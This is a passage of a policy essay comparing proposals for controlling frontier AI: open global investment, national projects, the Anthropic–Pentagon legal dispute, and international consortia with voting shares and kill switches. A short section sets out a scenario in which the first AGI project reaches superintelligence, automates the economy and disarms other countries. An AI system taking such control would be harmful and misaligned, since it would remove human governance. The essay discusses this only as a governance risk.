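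Bostrom concedes that lawmaking may be too slow if AI advances very quickly, just as nobody could run a military campaign by issuing regulations. The company and the government might then need to work closely together, through regular meetings with a task force, government officials working inside the company, or a public-private partnership. This would weaken the double veto, because officials who help run a project are less likely to stop it.

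### One company or many

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. The version with several companies is close to the present situation. Competition usually brings faster progress and lower prices, and investors who don't know which company will win can buy shares in all of them.

Supporters of a national project argue that a developer with a long lead can pause without being overtaken, and the argument for a single company is the same. To create that lead, the government could subsidize one company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and let it buy them without antitrust action. It could also require a license for frontier development and issue only one.

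A single licensed company would be a centralized project under private ownership. It would raise most of Hadshar and Davidson's worries about a government project and make the promises to investors less credible. A government that has granted a company its monopoly can get what it wants by threatening to revoke it, without seizing any shares. With several companies, the government has less power over each one, but none of them can safely slow down alone.

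### Is a national project more unequal?

Bostrom questions the assumption, common among people who favor public ownership, that it is fairer. He points out that Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned by the United States would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares public and private ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything.

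The coefficient comes from the Lorenz curve, a graph that ranks everyone in the world from those who hold the least of something to those who hold the most, and plots the share of the total held by the people counted so far. If everyone holds the same amount, the first 30% of people hold 30% of the total, so the curve is a straight diagonal and the area under it is 0.5. Inequality makes the curve sag, which shrinks this area, B. The Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

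Bostrom generously assumes that every American has an equal stake in the national project. The curve then stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and climbs in a straight line to 1 over the last 4.2%. The area under it is a thin triangle:

B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021

Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958 ≈ 0.96

Bostrom estimates that global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, a less unequal distribution than the national project's. Standard databases don't include a precise figure, so he starts from the coefficient for global wealth, about 0.89, and raises it because stocks are more concentrated than other wealth. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of public shares but about 35% of all wealth. Taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further, as would competition if it lowered prices.

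The difference is small and depends on that estimate. The overall coefficient equals the share of people who own nothing, plus the share who own something multiplied by the coefficient among those owners. If 20% of the world's people own stock and the coefficient among them is 0.8, the total is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, the same as for the national project. For the total to be 0.91 with the same share of owners, the coefficient among them would have to be only 0.55. The American figures make that doubtful, because if 1% of people own 54% of the shares, the coefficient is already 0.53 even if everyone else owns equal amounts of the rest.

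The calculation also depends heavily on the country. If a group of people own a project equally, the coefficient is 1 minus their share of the world's population.

| Who owns the project | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Americans, equally | 0.96 |
| Americans and citizens of the European Union, equally | about 0.90 |
| Chinese citizens, equally | about 0.83 |
| The world's shareholders, by Bostrom's estimate | 0.90–0.92 |
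| The world's shareholders, if 20% of people own stock and the coefficient among them is 0.8 | 0.96 |

By this measure, a Chinese national project would be fairer than open global investment. Few people who worry about control of AGI would find that persuasive, because they care about how a government would use its power as well as how many citizens it has.

Bostrom is also comparing a figure for control of the national project, which he imagines Americans sharing through equal votes, with a figure for wealth held in stocks. Dividends follow share ownership closely, so the coefficient is a reasonable guide to how the money would be distributed, but votes may not follow ownership at all. Share classes can concentrate votes, and even where each share has one vote, many owners leave the voting to someone else. Bostrom notes that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control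 about 25% of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500. If the owners of only 70% of the shares voted, those three would cast more than a third of the votes.

Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also delegate power to a few people. But citizens have one vote each and can remove their representatives. Savers' influence depends on how much they have invested, and if they dislike how a fund votes, they can only move their money, perhaps to one that votes the same way.

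Both arrangements are extremely unequal if judged only by who makes the decisions. A president and some officials would run the national project, and a board, a few founders and some asset managers would run the company. American officials could also overrule the company. A Brazilian shareholder in AGI Corp would have a tiny vote in the company and no say in the government that could shut it down.

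The calculation therefore somewhat supports the claim that open investment would spread profits more widely than an American national project. The poorest people would own almost nothing directly under either, though Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. The calculation doesn't show that open investment would spread control more widely, and the double veto is a better argument for that.

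### Thierer's case against government control

Thierer focuses more on reasons to keep the state out than on how private control should work. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" nationalization, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He argues that either would slow innovation, encourage favoritism, weaken the United States against its competitors and endanger free speech.

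On innovation, he argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. In a market, people find out because many companies try and most of them fail, and a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and products to support, and would tend to protect existing ones. This argument is persuasive for ordinary products but much weaker for a model whose first serious failure could kill many people, because they would not survive to learn from the error.

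On favoritism, Thierer draws on the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of existing companies. President Carter brought Kahn in to deal with this problem at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices, and Kahn concluded that the only remedy was to abolish the board. The board owned no airlines, so the example counts more against economic regulation than against public ownership. The FAA, Amodei's model for an AI regulator, outlived the board, so the history fits Amodei's plan at least as well as it fits Thierer's suspicion of licensing.

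Thierer also expects government direction to drive away the private investment that gave the United States its lead. He says it would copy the centralized approach of authoritarian regimes. But China leaves much of its AI development to competing private companies, so its contrast with the United States is less sharp than he suggests.

Thierer's concern about speech is stronger. People increasingly get their information from AI, and a government that owned part of a developer could press it to change what its models produce. *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, from Truth on the Market, makes a similar point about companies that shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe." Thierer's best evidence is U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. If a government can keep a steel plant open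 that way, it could probably influence a chatbot's answers about an election. He also cites the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses because he disliked their coverage. The government owns no part of those broadcasters, so keeping it from buying shares in AI developers would still leave it other ways to pressure them.

When the administration was moving to take 5% of OpenAI, Thierer added a financial objection in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*. He warned that if AI turned out to be a bubble, companies with government stakes might expect taxpayers to rescue them. He would address concerns about AI through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. Taxes could distribute the gains without public ownership, but general regulations would do less to stop a particular dangerous model,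 and he doesn't identify anyone in his essay who could stop one.

The two writers assign the functions of control differently:

| Function | Thierer | Bostrom, several companies | Bostrom, one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Private investors | Investors worldwide | Investors worldwide |
| Developing | Competing companies | Competing companies | One company with official backing |
| Deciding release and use | Companies | Companies, unless the government objects | The company, unless the government objects |
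| Making rules | Government, through general laws | Government, with laws for the AI sector | Government, which may also hold back competitors |
| Inspecting and stopping | Nobody before release | Government | Government |
| Distributing the gains | Markets and broad taxes | Dividends, prices and ordinary taxes | Dividends and ordinary taxes |

### The legitimacy objection

Nobody elected the people who run AI companies, yet their decisions affect everyone. Sanders makes this complaint from the left, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it from the right when he attacked "unelected tech executives." The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* quotes OpenAI itself as saying that some of these decisions shouldn't be left to "engineers or executives behind closed doors."

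The usual reply is that companies work within laws that elected governments make. Nobody elects the head of a drug company either, but the company can't sell a medicine without approval. This reply works well where such laws exist, as in Bostrom's model, which includes strong regulation. It works less well for frontier AI in the United States today, where the main federal arrangement is an accord that the companies may break without penalty.

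Another reply is that customers can switch to a different model, employees can resign and investors can sell their shares. These options give companies a reason to make useful products at reasonable prices, but they don't protect someone who never used a product and is harmed by an attack it made possible.

Bostrom replies that governments have the same problem on a world scale. Most people in the world cannot vote in the United States, and he thinks they would have even less influence over an American Manhattan Project for AI than over a company whose shares they could buy. The comparison is fair, though having to buy influence is a poor substitute for having a vote.

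Some critics object to rewarding the founders and early investors of these companies, who would become extremely rich by risking everyone's lives. Under open global investment, a government could tax those fortunes heavily, as long as it didn't confiscate them. Taxes would reduce the founders' wealth but leave them with their voting shares.

The objection is strongest for decisions that endanger other people and weakest for everyday product choices. Someone who prefers private firms can accept this and support giving a public authority the power to inspect and stop models, while leaving the other decisions to the companies.

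### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Decisions about use are hardest to assign when the customer is the government. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to do more than ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

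Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in letters dated March 3. No American company had ever received such a designation, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

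The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Pentagon's spokesperson calls mass surveillance of Americans illegal and denies any interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have had little effect on what the military did. Hegseth objected to letting a supplier impose them at all, and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military."

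He had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | District court in California, August 27, 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate against Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused the contract terms |
| Was there a security risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Yes, the Pentagon's concern was reasonable |
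| Result | Struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The law she applied defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted that argument. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security, and the day after the designation a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

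The appeals court gave the military more deference. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

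The judges were worried about partly different dangers. Lin showed that Anthropic could not interfere with a model after delivering it. Katsas's concern applies even without such interference, because a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has influenced its use before the customer receives it. The Pentagon can't remove trained refusals from a model as easily as it can delete a restriction from a contract. It can test for them, though, and Lin noted that the record didn't explain why the Pentagon's own testing would be inadequate.

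On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. The September ruling still stood on November 20, when Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

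Nobody in the case disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court so in May. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The dispute is over what else a company should lose for refusing the government's terms. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Most companies facing such a loss would accept the terms, and would then no longer decide how the government uses their models.

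The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army can't depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. That risk is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic on non-military work, as Hegseth's February order did.

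The Pentagon could easily buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break. Bostrom anticipates that when several companies compete, one that declines to build something harmful may only leave the business to another. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's AI in them. In Bostrom's single-company scenario, a refusal would have been a veto over the military, and it is hard to imagine any government tolerating that.

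The government put this pressure on Anthropic without owning any shares in it. That supports Thierer's fear of political interference, but it also shows that private ownership alone gives a company little protection. Several groups that usually oppose government control of business, including the libertarian Cato Institute, filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Congress could decide on the two disputed uses itself, by banning them or authorizing them with conditions. Until it does, a contract for "all lawful uses" leaves surveillance by AI regulated by laws that Congress mostly wrote before the technology existed.

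## International institutions

People who give this answer would give part of the control over frontier AI to an intergovernmental institution, which states create and govern together. Companies may advise it, work for it or even invest in it, but they have no vote. Supporters usually argue that AI needs international control because its effects cross borders. For example, a model trained in California can help a criminal attack a hospital in Poland.

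Most proposals copy one of three organizations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, builds machines that no single member could easily afford. Intelsat, founded in 1964, was a consortium whose member countries held shares in a worldwide network of communications satellites.

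| Form | Functions the international body would gain | What others would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate ("IAEA for AI") | Making rules; inspecting, and perhaps stopping | Companies own, develop and release models |
| Joint project ("CERN for AI") | Owning, developing, deciding release and use | Governments regulate use at home |
| Shareholding consortium ("Intelsat for AI") | Owning, deciding release and use, distributing the gains | Companies develop models under contract |

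An inspectorate would leave companies competing under common rules, whereas a joint project or consortium would usually replace them with a single centralized developer. Someone can therefore support an international inspector but oppose an international developer. People also use these labels loosely, and some who call for a "CERN for AI" mean a safety research laboratory that would never compete to build frontier models.

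*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four institutions: a safety laboratory of that kind, an expert commission like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a standards organization that might monitor compliance, and a partnership to spread access to AI, like the vaccine alliance Gavi. The paper leaves open how to persuade states to take part and whether standards could keep up with the technology. Three years later, only the expert commission has a clear counterpart at the United Nations.

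### An inspectorate backed by chip controls

Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries benefit from the technology, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. He would persuade states to take part by controlling their access to chips. At first the agency would mostly check paperwork, for example to see whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it would monitor data centers remotely, and eventually it might send inspectors. Belfield expects this to be slow, since the IAEA had existed for more than a decade before it agreed on its model for inspections.

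Belfield's agency would examine individual companies and data centers. He contrasts it with a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organization that would certify whole countries, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. Certifying countries would expose fewer company secrets, but it would rely on each government to supervise its own developers honestly.

The agency's standards would be backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement", modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty restricts the export of nuclear material to countries that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Belfield's version would work in stages:

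1. Each advanced AI chip would get a unique identity in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to start one.
2. Auditors would check at random that chips were where the registry placed them. A trusted computer could also send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a late reply would suggest that someone had moved the chip farther away.
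3. Members would stop selling advanced chips to any country that the agency found was not meeting its standards.

The threat could work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't rely on a stockpile. The companies that matter most are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those five governments agreed, most others would have a reason to join. Belfield concedes that the plan would also encourage smuggling and domestic chip industries. Countries shut out of the market might resent it, as some resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only a few countries to have the bomb.

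Critics of the IAEA comparison say that governments agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons but don't agree about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that testing will supply evidence of the danger. It has supplied some. The British government's tests of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 found hacking abilities that no model had a year earlier. But the US government still rejected international control that September, so better evidence has not yet produced agreement.

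Another criticism is that AI is software, which is harder to count than uranium. Belfield answers that training a frontier model takes huge data centers and a lot of electricity, which are easy to find. His answer is convincing only as long as training needs these resources, and he accepts that large improvements in algorithms would weaken his plan. It also applies only to training. Unlike uranium, a finished model can be copied, so a thief can steal it and leave the original in place.

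Another weakness of the comparison is that the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to open. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading countries, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China. Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. That agency would inspect only one side of the race that people worry about most.

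### Belfield's allied project

Belfield would add a joint development project to the inspectorate. He prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter jet program, which the United States led and in which allies received work and technology according to how much they paid. He acknowledges that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns. He also sees why people compare the project to CERN, since the cost of frontier training is outgrowing most budgets, as the cost of particle accelerators did. But rivals can share CERN because its physics has little military use, and he considers a joint AI project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable.

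The project would be a public-private partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. It would begin with one pilot model. If that went well, the project would grow and absorb its competitors, perhaps by getting first claim on new chips. The data centers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies.

Belfield ranks the allied project against a private project and a national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These ranks are his own judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because the allied project's other advantages depend on it getting started.

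Most of those advantages also depend on the allies having real influence. Belfield considers giving each country a veto, giving each country one vote, or weighting votes by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three for fear of deadlock or of being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions and consult its allies, who could complain or leave. The allies have some bargaining power, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry. But the East Asian countries also depend on the United States to defend them. If Belfield's prediction is right, the allied project is close to an American national project with foreign contributors, and its supporters belong in the section on national governments as much as in this one.

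### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a consortium whose partners would have formal votes. He presents the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but he includes a draft treaty with percentages and voting rules, so readers can work out which partners would prevail in a disagreement.

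The consortium would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are included because of their place in the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations without the consortium's approval. They would also accept checks to confirm that their models could not automate much of AI research. The consortium would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the results.

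Countries that stayed out could still be "in good standing" if they respected the training limit and didn't attack members. They would receive part of the profits, the right to buy access to some models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would be cut off from all AI-related trade.

| Shareholder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
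| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders, together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing, together | 10% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |

The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. MacAskill acknowledges that this underrepresents most of humanity, but defends it by assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence.

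### Who would win the votes

Votes are in proportion to equity. Ordinary decisions need a majority, and major decisions need two thirds, or about 66.7%. The major decisions include choosing the company that develops AGI, limiting what values it may build in, deploying a model, publishing its weights, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty. If every share carries a vote, the results are as follows:

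| Who votes in favor | Share | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |
| United States and countries in good standing | 62% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and all later members | 75% | Passes | Passes |

The United States can therefore make any ordinary decision by itself, and no major decision can pass without it. Its partners can block a major decision that it wants, but only with more than a third of all the votes, which is about 70% of the votes the United States doesn't hold. The eight other founders can't do this on their own, because they have only 15%.

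Companies may buy part of the 23% of shares reserved for later members, but their shares don't vote, and countries would buy the rest in stages. If unsold and non-voting shares aren't counted, the United States, with 52% of all shares, would have two thirds of the votes on its own whenever 78% or less of the shares can vote. Before any of the 23% is sold, only 77% can vote, which gives the United States 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% of the votes. It could then choose the developer, deploy the first model and amend the treaty without any other member's support.

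MacAskill's summary of the plan avoids this problem. It fixes the American vote at 52% and requires two thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision, a condition missing from the draft treaty. The two-thirds requirement would matter more to the partners than their equity. With nine founders, six would have to agree, so any four could stop the United States, however small their shares.

They would also have physical means of stopping the project. Half of its computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. The leaders of every founding country could use kill switches in the data centers, and each country would hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. As a milder alternative, each founding country could own some of the chips and could destroy only those.

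The partners have the least power over pausing. Two thirds of the votes must approve a general safety policy for development, but the draft does not list starting or delaying a training run as a major decision, so the United States could set the pace alone within that policy. It could also veto any penalty for its own violations, because enforcement is a major decision.

Under this plan, the US would mostly be in control, though its partners could sometimes block decisions. MacAskill more or less agrees, reassuring American readers that "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens." The partners' power still matters, because in a purely American project no foreign government could formally refuse anything. If the founders' clause or the kill switches survived negotiation, model releases would be under real international control. If neither did, the plan would be hard to distinguish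 from Belfield's.

The original Intelsat also began with a dominant United States, which held about 61% of the initial shares, and other countries gained power later. MacAskill hopes to repeat this by making the first treaty temporary. The members would settle permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. But the partners might have less bargaining power by then. The United States would have let them join because it needed their chips, money and researchers, and AGI might make all three easier to replace.

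### The case for sharing control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why even a limited check on one government could be valuable. The argument is that the first AGI project might turn into a world government without anyone having planned it:

1. Whoever runs the project decides which instructions and values its AI follows.
2. If AGI can quickly design better AI, the project may reach superintelligence while everyone else is far behind.
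3. It could then automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries, so its managers would decide what happened next.

Under these conditions, a company's rules for choosing its board would become the constitution of the world. A national project would give one government that same power, and nobody outside could remove it if it became a dictatorship. If several governments shared control, the others could resist one that did. This is the best argument for an international project, but it depends on a very fast and concentrated takeoff. The essay claims only that this scenario makes shared control more attractive, and leaves other considerations aside.

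Sharing control has a drawback even in this scenario, because a coalition that contains the democratic world's main military powers and chip suppliers leaves fewer outsiders strong enough to restrain it. The restraint would have to come from inside the coalition, and MacAskill's draft treaty provides little internal restraint if the United States is the member that turns authoritarian.

The essay recommends fixing each country's votes in advance, because after AGI a country might create millions of digital people and could then take over under a rule of one person, one vote. The essay also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that includes every country, partly because the United States would probably refuse the latter. It also argues that going from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, whereas going from hundreds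 of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. Comparing ratios makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss, but the loss looks much larger when measured by the number of people left out, which would be more than seven billion.

According to Forethought's comparison of the alternatives, a coalition would also have more legitimacy than a project run by the United States alone, and it could pool its members' resources and extend their lead. A project led by the United Nations would be more legitimate still, but members of the Security Council could deadlock it. However, a coalition would be less likely than a UN project to include China, so it might intensify the race with China, like the American merger that Hadshar and Davidson warn about.

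### Bostrom's objections

Bostrom, who would rather leave development to companies with shareholders around the world, doubts that an international project could protect its secrets. CERN can employ people from many countries because it has little to hide. A similar AI laboratory would have to stop its staff, some of whom might have diplomatic protection, from stealing models. Limiting the project to close allies would reduce this problem but not solve it. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. But many of the other atomic spies were American, so keeping allies out would not have made that project safe either.

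Another objection is that governments could take years or decades to negotiate and build an effective institution, which might then work more slowly than a company. MacAskill's plan partly avoids this because the consortium would hire companies to develop the AI. Their engineers could work as fast as they do now, but the consortium would still need a two-thirds vote to deploy what they built. Governments would also have to fund the institution. MacAskill would let companies and individuals invest without getting a vote, which brings his plan closer to Bostrom's.

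Bostrom also points out that an international project doesn't remove its competitors. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries responded to Intelsat by creating their own network, Intersputnik, and several countries launched national or regional satellites. Members of MacAskill's proposed project would promise to give up independent frontier training, but China would be bound only if it joined. A worldwide monopoly would need a binding agreement among all states capable of frontier training. Bostrom asks whether states willing to sign one might also be willing to leave frontier development to a company whose shares they could buy.

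Bostrom admits that China could conceivably close its own projects in favor of an intergovernmental body but refuse to do so for an American company, though he thinks this is a remote possibility at present. He also grants that an official collaboration between governments might seem a more fitting way to bring AGI into the world. Foreign governments would also have a financial reason to prefer it, because the United States would tax an American company's profits before foreign shareholders received them.

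MacAskill tentatively concluded that an international project is the best feasible option, but he has since become less sure. He now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have fairly modest effects, which would make the first project less able to dominate everyone else. He also gives more weight to the possibility that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of misaligned AI, which would reduce the need for a monopoly that can slow down. He had already worried that such an unusual institution would make poor decisions or concentrate too much power.

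### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposes global control of AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said, "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. In the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President JD Vance had used the previous summit, in Paris, to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. This is a setback for Belfield's plan, because he had expected countries to develop common safety standards at these summits, which began in Britain in 2023, and to build his agency on them.

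President Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on September 22, as Datoc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*. He called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" while Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for such oversight, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Kratsios then told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt to create a global system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no reason to pause development and wanted countries to make their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

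The administration does want international partnerships. At a June meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on technology supply chains, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative to global governance (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A group like this could one day supply the members for an allied project, since it is organized around the same chips. For now its purpose is commercial, and it gives no foreign government a say over American models.

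China supports international institutions and has founded one. On July 16, 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The other founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports.

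Xi called the organization an answer to the Global South, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The state news agency describes the organization's aims as beneficial, safe and fair AI for all humanity, and mentions no power to inspect a developer or stop a model. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies," an objection that would also apply to MacAskill's nine founders.

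China appears to accept international oversight of AI, but only within limits. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose oversight within the UN framework, yet the Shanghai organization is outside the UN system. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasts Xi with Trump, who wants to leave AI "exactly where it is." But the British think tank Chatham House argues that China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If so, Beijing wants an international forum and Washington doesn't, but neither would accept inspectors with real access to its own developers. Chatham House expects effective international rules to come, if at all, only after a crisis has made inaction worse than cooperation.

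### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, neither of which controls any AI. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council the following month that they would give every country "a seat at the table", according to a UN transcript.

The panel first met on March 3, 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but that governments will ignore findings that take no account of political realities. Ho and colleagues had predicted the same difficulty for their expert commission.

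The panel published a preliminary report on July 1. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that science could not yet guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act, which is a problem for Belfield's hope that evidence will bring governments together.

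The first dialogue opened in Geneva five days later. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups took part over two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In their September summary, the co-chairs acknowledged that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

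South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will chair the next dialogue, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must also lead talks among governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The results will go to a UN review of digital policy in September 2027. If the talks succeed, they will produce a shared list of priorities, but governments would still have to negotiate any institution with the power to inspect a model or stop its release.

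## Multistakeholder bodies

Supporters of multistakeholder bodies want non-state parties, such as companies, researchers, charities or ordinary citizens, to share in decisions about frontier AI. Governments may take part as well. Supporters mostly want these bodies to handle rules and inspections, and would leave owning and training the models to companies.

Many institutions consult outsiders, so it is more useful to classify them by who can vote. Companies and civil society groups spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, but only governments will negotiate its priorities in New York, which makes it intergovernmental. MacAskill's consortium is also intergovernmental, because companies could buy shares in it but would get no votes. The International Labour Organization was created by a treaty between states, but it gives votes to both governments and outside groups. Each country sends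 two delegates from its government, one from employers and one from workers, and all four vote separately.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental institution | Member states | The IAEA |
| Public-private partnership | A government and firms, each in its own part of the work | DuPont's plutonium works for the Manhattan Project |
| Industry self-regulation | Firms | The audits by company boards in the White House accord |
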